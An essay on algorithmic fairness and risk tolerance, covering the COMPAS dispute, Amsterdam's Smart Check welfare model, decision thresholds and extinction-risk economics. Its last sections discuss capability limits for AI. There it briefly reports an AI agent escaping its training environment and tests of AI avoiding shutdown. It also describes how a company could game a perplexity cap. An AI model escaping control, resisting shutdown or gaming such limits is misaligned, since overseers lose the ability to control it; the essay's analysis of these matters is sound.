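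In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. A single cutoff for everyone therefore produces a higher false positive rate for black defendants. The least harmful way to equalise the rates would be to use a cutoff of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two cutoffs, but the argument only works this way round.) Courts would then detain some white defendants who were less dangerous than black defendants they released. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that black communities could suffer as well, because people mostly commit violent crime against others in their own community.

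Another, worse way to equalise the rates is to throw away information. Corbett-Davies and Goel gave low-risk and high-risk black defendants the same average score, and kept enlarging these mixed groups until the false positive rates were equal. By then the quality of the predictions had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The black defendants still above the cutoff were there by chance rather than because they were the most dangerous.

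A group's false positive rate can improve when life gets worse for the group. Suppose a court wrongly detains 100 of the 500 defendants in group A who wouldn't reoffend. Police then start arresting people in that group for minor drug offences, and the court releases all 500 of the new defendants because they're low-risk. The court still wrongly detains 100 people, but the false positive rate has halved, from 100 in 500 to 100 in 1,000, because police arrested 500 more people.

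Calibration, the only measure Hedden's argument doesn't rule out, is easy to abuse. A bank that wants to turn away black applicants could score people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white people in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, and the bank can still reject reliable black borrowers who live in poor areas. Scores can also be calibrated for one trait but not another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but among people with a score of 7, less than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men.

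Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather give everyone the most accurate score possible, using sex or race where that improves accuracy, and then apply one cutoff. Their criticism of error rates is persuasive, but their alternative still depends on values. Engineers can estimate *r*, but someone has to set *b* and *c* and decide whether to predict arrests or something closer to actual crime. Treating equally risky people alike is also a moral view, and Corbett-Davies and Goel admit it doesn't suit every case. For instance, if detention does more damage to black defendants than to white ones, different cutoffs may be justified.

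Equalising error rates also doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, looked at several policy problems and challenged the common belief that fairness necessarily makes predictions worse. Their finding is consistent with the theorems, which are about conflicts between different kinds of fairness. Suppose a city can afford to help 100 families and ranks applicants by need. Families just above the cutoff will have almost the same scores as those just below it. If the city replaces ten families that each have a 52% chance of needing help with ten from another group that each have a 50% chance, it can expect to help only 0.2 fewer families in need. The loss is larger when the cutoffs have to move a long way, as they did in the Broward County calculation.

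### Changing the decision

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks the argument about measures is too narrow. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), he imagines a court with a perfect risk score. The score would satisfy both sides in the COMPAS dispute, because it would label nobody wrongly. But in a society where discrimination has left black people at higher risk of committing crimes, a court using it would still jail a larger share of black defendants. Green thinks this would punish them for disadvantages that others had imposed.

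Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination helped create the difference in risk, but they deny that this makes an accurate score unfair. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether the estimate has to be fair or what people do with it. Hedden treats these as separate questions, and his advice is close to Green's. He says that a fair prediction can still contribute to an unjust result, and that the best remedy may be to change the tax code or the bail rules rather than the algorithm.

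Green proposes two kinds of reform. One reduces the difference between groups before anyone makes a prediction, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing. The other makes a bad score less harmful. Some American jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for people accused of misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that they saw no increase in reoffending. Other jurisdictions respond to high risk with practical support instead of jail. Green also cites research finding that pretrial detention reduces crime in the short term but makes people more likely to offend later, with no net effect.

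Chouldechova's mathematics helps show why this could work. She considers a court that gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high-risk label. Among people who won't reoffend, the average black defendant's sentence exceeds the average white defendant's by the difference in false positive rates times the extra time the label adds. With the COMPAS rates of 45% and 23%, a label that adds ten months produces an average gap of 2.2 months. If the label adds only one month, the gap is about a week. The court could therefore remove most of the gap without changing the model. Green's other reform aims to change the base rates, and if those became equal, the theorems would no longer apply.

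"Escaping" the impossibility overstates what Green's reforms would do, though. A judge who must decide a case today can't wait for better schools. And if a high-risk label brings help instead of jail, people may complain that the model overlooks their group, and the argument would shift to false negative rates. That argument would at least be about something less serious than jail. The reforms also need political support, and someone who thinks judges are already too lenient will probably oppose them. Still, Green is right that people who treat the choice of measure as the whole moral question have usually taken the punishment for granted.

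### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare model with nearly every safeguard that experts recommend, then let outsiders study it. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and in a technical companion, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

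When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted it to send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of real errors. They estimated it could save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. They were also anxious to avoid another scandal, after biased algorithms elsewhere in the Netherlands had led to false accusations against thousands of families.

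The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal someone's ethnic background. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, Smart Check only gave advice. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

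However, the model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the habits of the officials who had chosen those cases. The city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the people in the training data had that label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

Lighthouse Reports compared the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

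| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the measure in the second row, the model looks biased against Dutch applicants, because flags against them were wrong more often. By the other measures, it looks biased against non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the third row so that mistaken investigations would burden each group equally.

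This was a defensible choice, but it meant that a model could pass the city's test and still wrongly flag innocent non-Dutch applicants more often than innocent Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the others were labelled worth investigating, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was innocent. If the city had got the third row to 14% for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others, which would have given innocent non-Dutch applicants good reason to complain.

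### Correction and pilot

In 2022, the city ran the model on recent applications, and staff checked the results without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, and found that they erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

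To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose files had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more. Among applicants whose files hadn't, they did the reverse. This weakened the association in the training data between a foreigner's circumstances and wrongdoing. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out files that deserved scrutiny.

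The correction widened the gap in the share of wrong flags. It also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city hadn't looked for. Lighthouse Reports describes the first increase as mathematically guaranteed, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. They rule out equality on every measure at once, but they allow a better model to narrow several gaps together.

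The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee that represents welfare recipients, had not. Its objections led the city to drop age and several other variables. The council still asked the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment, which it thought affected people's fundamental rights. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study that found similar distrust among benefit recipients, which a hypothetical right of appeal reduced only slightly.

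Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model. But the city could not say for certain that it wasn't discriminating, and in November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

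### Was the failure moral or technical?

The theorems had little to do with why Amsterdam's pilot failed, so the failure does not prove that nobody can engineer fairness. The city wanted equality on only one measure, which is always possible in principle. The model did not meet the city's own standard or reduce the number of investigations. Under the counterfactual test, a better model with the same values might have passed, so the immediate failure was technical.

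Part of the problem was probably easy to fix. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because the cutoff was too low, and that the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since dividing 1,600 applications into groups leaves few in each. The people in the training data may also have been too different from those who applied in 2023.

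Collecting better data would also have raised a moral question. The city could have investigated a random sample of applicants, including people whose files showed nothing suspicious, to learn what ordinary applicants are like. That would have given the engineers the data they needed, but it would have put innocent people through the intrusion that Smart Check was supposed to reduce.

Values also influenced the decision to stop. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that this was a decision too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. A city that cared only about whether the model was less biased than its employees might have kept testing. But Smart Check had shown no advantage in accuracy to offset its bias, so stopping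 was reasonable even if AI and human staff were held to the same standard.

A model that passed every test would still have had opponents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to judging people by data about past behaviour, and better accuracy doesn't answer that objection. He also pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, which engineers can test for, at least where the group is large enough. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought all the protocols had obscured political questions such as when profiling is justified.

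De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The same mathematics would apply to it as to Smart Check, and it would probably make some of the same mistakes, but a person it wrongly flagged might only get an unnecessary letter.

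## Who decides what cost and what risk are acceptable

A wrong flag that leads to an unnecessary letter does little harm, but one that stops someone's rent money can end in an eviction. It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when mistakes do less harm. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, the rule is to act on a flag when the probability that it is correct exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad it is to act on a wrong flag and how bad it is to ignore a correct one. Engineers can estimate the probability, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give each harm.

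### A threshold for one household

Suppose the imaginary welfare office thinks there is a probability *p* that a household's claim is false. If the office stops the payment and the household is honest, the mistake has a cost, C_FP (FP for "false positive"). If the office keeps paying and the claim is false, that mistake has a cost too, C_FN (FN for "false negative"). Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of each option is the cost of the possible mistake multiplied by its probability:

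- Stopping the payment: (1 − *p*) × C_FP
- Continuing to pay: *p* × C_FN

The office should stop the payment when that has the lower expected cost, so when *p* × C_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Rearranging gives a threshold:

**Stop the payment when *p* > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)**

If wrongly stopping a benefit is as bad as paying a false claim, the threshold for stopping the benefit is a 0.5 probability that the claim is false. If wrongly stopping it is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A household with a 60% chance of having made a false claim would lose its benefit under the first threshold and keep it under the second. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the threshold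 is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The welfare office falls far short of these standards. Lowering its cutoff score from 90 to 80 stops payments to another 1,600 households, of which 300 have broken the rules, so each has about a 19% chance of having done so. The scores themselves are not probabilities, but officials who stop those payments are using a probability threshold of 0.19 or less. With a threshold of 0.8, they couldn't justify stopping payments on the score alone even to households scoring above 90, because only 56% of them have broken the rules. They would need better evidence or a milder response than cutting off the rent.

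The rule doesn't specify whose losses to count. The office may count only the staff time needed to reverse a wrongful stop, but the household may lose its home. Anyone who thinks every household has a right to a hearing before its money stops would reject the rule altogether.

### Can experts supply the facts and leave the values to others?

The obvious way to divide the work is for engineers to estimate *p* and elected officials to set the costs. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar division since the 1950s.

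Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid moral judgements, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

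Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do with it. This describes risk-scoring software quite well, since the software can output 30% and a minister can set the threshold. But Rudner had anticipated the reply. To report 30%, somebody must accept that 30% is the right figure and stop checking at some point.

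Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at decisions that scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were ambiguous. A pathologist who counts the doubtful cases as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, which protects the public but may burden industry with needless rules. Someone has to decide how to classify those cases, and a politician who sees only the final percentage can't undo that decision.

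AI developers face the same difficulty when they decide which ambiguous actions by a model to count as attempted attacks. But Douglas's argument doesn't make every estimate a matter of opinion, because pathologists can report how many slides were doubtful and give the result for both readings. If the result barely changes, their values made little difference. The division of labour between engineers and officials is worth keeping, provided the engineers show the officials where they had to use their own judgement.

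### What fairness costs in public safety

Officials can choose better if they know the downsides of each option. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated how much each of three kinds of fairness would reduce public safety if courts used it to decide whom to detain before trial.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" proves that a single risk threshold for everyone, the rule Corbett-Davies and Goel later used, gives the best balance between preventing crime and avoiding detention. The threshold, *c*, is the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented.

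They estimated the size of the loss with a risk model built from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the county in the COMPAS dispute. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. Without a fairness requirement, the court would detain the riskiest 30%, but meeting one means detaining some less risky people and releasing the same number of riskier ones.

| Fairness requirement | Detainees the court would otherwise release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
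|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for black and white defendants | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Ignoring fairness also has a downside. If the court applied the same threshold to everyone, it would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who didn't go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones.

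These figures don't determine whether equal false positive rates are worth a 7% increase in violent crime. Someone who lives in a violent neighbourhood may well disagree with someone whose brother is in jail awaiting trial, and the same person can be in both situations.

The percentages also depend on how many defendants are detained. Corbett-Davies and colleagues set the detention rate at 30% because COMPAS rated that share of defendants as medium or high risk. They also showed that fixing the number of detainees is equivalent to fixing *c*, since the risk posed by the least risky person a court detains shows how much crime the court thinks a detention must prevent to be justified. A court that simply follows the software's categories has therefore adopted a value for *c* without discussing it. A court could also meet the fairness requirement without any increase in crime by jailing more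 people, but this would harm the additional detainees instead of crime victims.

The trade-off between fairness and safety isn't fixed, either. The estimates come from one county and use arrests as a substitute for crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that courts could give released defendants social support to reduce reoffending. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani found that the loss of accuracy was negligible in the public policy problems they studied. More recent work, such as *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), studies the *Pareto frontier*, the set of decision rules that can't be made fairer without sacrificing some of the decision maker's other goals, or the reverse. Engineers can find that frontier, and better data may move it. They can also tell a court if its present rule is far from the frontier, in which case the court could become both fairer and safer before it has to give up one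 for the other.

### How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

Some economists have applied the same reasoning to human survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University examines how long a society should keep using an AI technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

In a simple version of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The society can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has gained. If it stops after *T* years, its expected wellbeing is the probability that it has survived multiplied by the wellbeing of the survivors:

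**e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))**

*δ* is the annual risk, *g* is the growth rate, *c₀* is initial consumption, and *u* converts consumption into wellbeing. Another year of AI increases consumption but puts everything at risk. The society should stop using AI when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, or 10 times with these numbers.

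Jones takes a year of life in the United States today to be worth about six years' consumption. This ratio is less than 10, so the society should start using AI. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio eventually reaches 10. How soon depends on how quickly additional wealth loses its value, which economists represent with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if *γ* is 3, a quarter as much.

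| *γ* | Years of AI | Total rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Two societies that agree on the facts about growth and danger could reasonably accept different risks of extinction, one as high as one in three and the other no more than one in fifty, depending on how much each values being very rich. When *γ* is 2, even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so no amount of growth could justify a one-off risk above 14%.

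Facts matter just as much in this model, and nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of two. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below six, so the society shouldn't use the technology at all, whether *γ* is 1, 2 or 3.

Jones also considers AI that prevents ordinary deaths, which makes much larger risks acceptable. If AI cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double from 100 years to 200. People who cared only about their life expectancy would accept a risk of up to 50% for this, even if their income didn't rise. Extra years of life don't lose their appeal in the way that extra wealth does as people get richer.

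The weakest part of the model is probably the value it puts on a year of life. Economists estimate this value partly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. But a roofer who accepts a small risk of dying for higher wages expects family, friends and country to carry on afterwards. It is hard to see how anyone could infer from those wages what it would be worth to prevent the end of all three. The model also assumes a nonexistent single decision maker who weighs everything on behalf of everyone.

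### Bostrom's case for hurrying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI, takes the argument about longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, in this case ageing.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence, if all went well, would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the rate healthy 20-year-olds die now, people could then expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would raise people's life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

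That figure is less shocking than it looks because it compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Waiting is a third option, and it can easily be better. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Around 8% of people alive today would die during the wait, but about 83% of people alive today would reach the long life, compared with 80% if nobody waited. In Bostrom's fuller models, which include this kind of safety progress, the best strategy under many assumptions is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully.

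Bostrom deliberately takes a *person-affecting* view, which considers only people who already exist. On that view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of all future generations adds nothing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had calculated that if future people count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers give opposite advice about speed mainly because they count different people, and no experiment could show which way of counting is right.

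The comparison with surgery is also incomplete, because a patient can refuse an operation, and if it goes wrong, only the patient dies. Nobody has asked most people whether they consent to superintelligence, and their answers would differ. An 85-year-old woman with heart failure has little to lose from haste and could gain centuries of life, while her great-grandson could wait thirty years and still benefit. Parents might also refuse a gamble with their children's lives that they would gladly take with their own.

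Other parts of the argument are factual. In his calculation, Bostrom assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence would cure ageing and that people would get the treatment. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as engineered organisms, so postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. People who agreed completely about ethics could still disagree about whether delay makes humanity safer overall, because that depends on how large the risk from AI is compared with all the others.

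### Laws that define the harm but not the odds

Governments have started to write acceptable risk into law, but mostly without setting a numerical limit. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) draws on work by the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin to list the tasks of any risk-based regulator, including defining what level of risk is acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act largely leaves this decision to the providers of AI systems. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets welfare or a job, to find the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for acceptable risk, and the provider makes the first judgment because it runs the risk management system. These duties were originally due to apply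 from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring and welfare.

The Act does make some tradeoffs itself. It bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring and most live face recognition by police in public places. But police may still use live face recognition to look for missing people or prevent a terrorist attack, so the legislators weighed privacy against safety and decided when safety should take priority.

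California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people and banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments adopted California's figures and removed the ban.

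These numbers describe the size of a disaster but not how likely it must be before a company has to hold a model back. "Material" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. The California law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, but the developers choose those thresholds. The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that builds up slowly. A program that wrongly cut off rent money for thousands of households in hundreds of towns would probably not count, however great the total harm.

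Regulators in other fields have set numerical thresholds for risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated an industrial hazard as generally intolerable if it imposes on any member of the public a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. The 1% annual risk in Jones's example is a hundred times that threshold.

It matters who decides what risk is acceptable, because the people who gain from a risk may not be the ones who would suffer from it. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 in total and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000. The release is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. Now suppose that the company collects the whole benefit but would bear only a tenth of the damage, because it would go bankrupt before paying for the rest. It would expect to profit at any risk below 10%. Even if its managers estimated the danger perfectly and cared no more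 about money than anyone else does, they would still accept up to ten times too much risk.

Fry's deeper objection is that some AI dangers are not really risks, because nobody can calculate their probability. A meat inspector can test a carcass for salmonella, and health officials know roughly how many people a contaminated batch will make ill. No comparable test exists for whether a future model will escape human control. Fry also argues that the idea of risk always contains a judgement about whose interests matter, so regulators who rely on it tend to repeat existing inequalities. Both points are reasons to distrust a precise figure. But a government that refuses to name a figure still allows some models and blocks others, and the level of danger it has accepted is then harder to see.

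### A speed limit for AI

In late November 2026, leading figures at OpenAI proposed that AI companies set their own limits. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests a way to measure capability.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*. They measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

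On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the suggestion into a broader proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they give keeping people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) summarises the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

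Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, details the exchange.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

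A limit on pretraining would also give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. So a badly chosen limit could make AI more dangerous.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Its perplexity on such text would therefore be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen et al. also worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place. Capabilities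 could then jump if a company broke the agreement or a rival stole the methods.

This dispute is about measurement, and evidence could largely settle it. The companies can check which scores best predict what a model can do. Kaplan wants to track the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures, including how computing power is divided between different kinds of work. The companies could use several measures together.

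How much risk to run is a different question, and neither company has answered it. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't settle it, just as a speedometer helps drivers obey a speed limit but doesn't determine what the limit should be. Constantin writes that Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that broke it. They want that limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test is only partly technical, because monitors miss things and somebody has to decide how often they may miss an attack before a model is too dangerous to train.

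Larsen and colleagues separate the two disputes more clearly than most. They think perplexity is a flawed measure and that other proposals would be better, but they would still welcome a limit based on it. They aren't much troubled by how hard it is to set the limit, because they believe companies should slow down now. Someone could accept all their technical criticisms and still reasonably reject the limit, either because they thought the danger was small or because they shared Bostrom's concern for people dying of old age in the meantime.

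Recent evidence gives some support for hurrying the discussion. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The data measure how well 13 models predict OpenAI's own code, so they may not show how quickly AI is improving at other tasks. But if the trend is real, AI could reach a threshold that looks distant today before anyone has agreed on what to do about it.

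Altman and Brockman reported that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training environment. They want shared rules partly so that careful companies don't fall behind. They are right that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but for now the companies are deciding.

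### How much of the dispute is about facts?

Differences in willingness to gamble may not explain why people disagree about slowing AI. The best evidence for this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree.

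One study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 160 and had barely changed since the start.

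Differences in ethics can't easily explain that gap, because the organisers asked how likely a catastrophe was, not how bad it would be or what anyone should do about it. Both groups expected very powerful AI to arrive by 2100. Their median answers were also close, at 40% and 30%, when the organisers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics mainly expected slower change and thought people would have time to respond. They also wanted strong evidence before believing a claim as extraordinary as extinction within a lifetime.

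Suppose everyone involved applied the threshold rule and agreed to tolerate at most a 1% risk of catastrophe. The worried group would demand a halt and the sceptics would carry on, though they had the same values. The same would happen at any tolerance between 0.12% and 20%, a range that includes two of the three results in the table from Jones's model. Values would decide the matter only for people whose tolerance fell outside that range. Someone who followed Bostrom's calculation and ignored the option of waiting would go ahead even at a 20% risk, while someone who gave full weight to all future generations might refuse even at 0.12%.

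For catastrophic risks, people seem to disagree about the facts at least as much as about what is acceptable. The welfare office, by contrast, can get its numbers by counting from its files. The minister and the claimants may then agree on every number and still argue about the cutoff.

The study has limits as evidence about the wider public. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed about the probability. A group chosen for its disagreements about growth, ageing or future generations might have split along different lines. The forecasts may also depend on the participants' values. By Rudner's argument, someone who asks for strong evidence before believing in a catastrophe has taken a position on which mistake would be worse.

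Even if the dispute is factual, evidence may not settle it soon enough for governments, which can't wait until 2100 to see who was right. The organisers looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. Even the best of these, such as whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, would have closed only a small part of the gap. Since then, both sides have also had the 2026 break-ins to argue about.

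A government given two estimates of the risk from AI, 20% and 0.12%, has to combine them, and the method it uses can change its decision. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 1.5%. A government willing to accept a 5% risk would therefore stop AI development if its advisers used the first method and allow it if they used the second. Statisticians can test which method has worked better for elections and wars, but they have no record of past extinctions to test it on.

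## How much to automate, and what human judgement costs

In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes, after residents pressed the city to let people choose where to dig. The people found far fewer bad pipes. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) lists the episode among signs of public unease about machines making decisions. Even though the tool was more accurate and scoring pipes demeans no one, residents had good reason to want somebody they could hold responsible, because Flint's officials had let lead into the drinking water.

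People give three main reasons for keeping a decision human:

- **Accuracy:** a person may notice something the machine misses.
- **Accountability:** somebody should have to explain the decision, answer for it and put it right.
- **The worth of a human judge:** people may care about who judges them, even if the result would be the same.

Accuracy can justify paying a human reviewer only if the reviewer catches enough errors to be worth the wages. The other two reasons can justify keeping a reviewer who is slower, more expensive and no more accurate than the machine, because they aren't about getting the right answer more often. Jury trials are slow, for instance, but many people would keep them even if a computer made no more mistakes than a jury.

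A claimant who asks to speak to a person could have any of these reasons. One way to find out is to ask whether they would still want a person if the machine were more accurate.

### What European law requires

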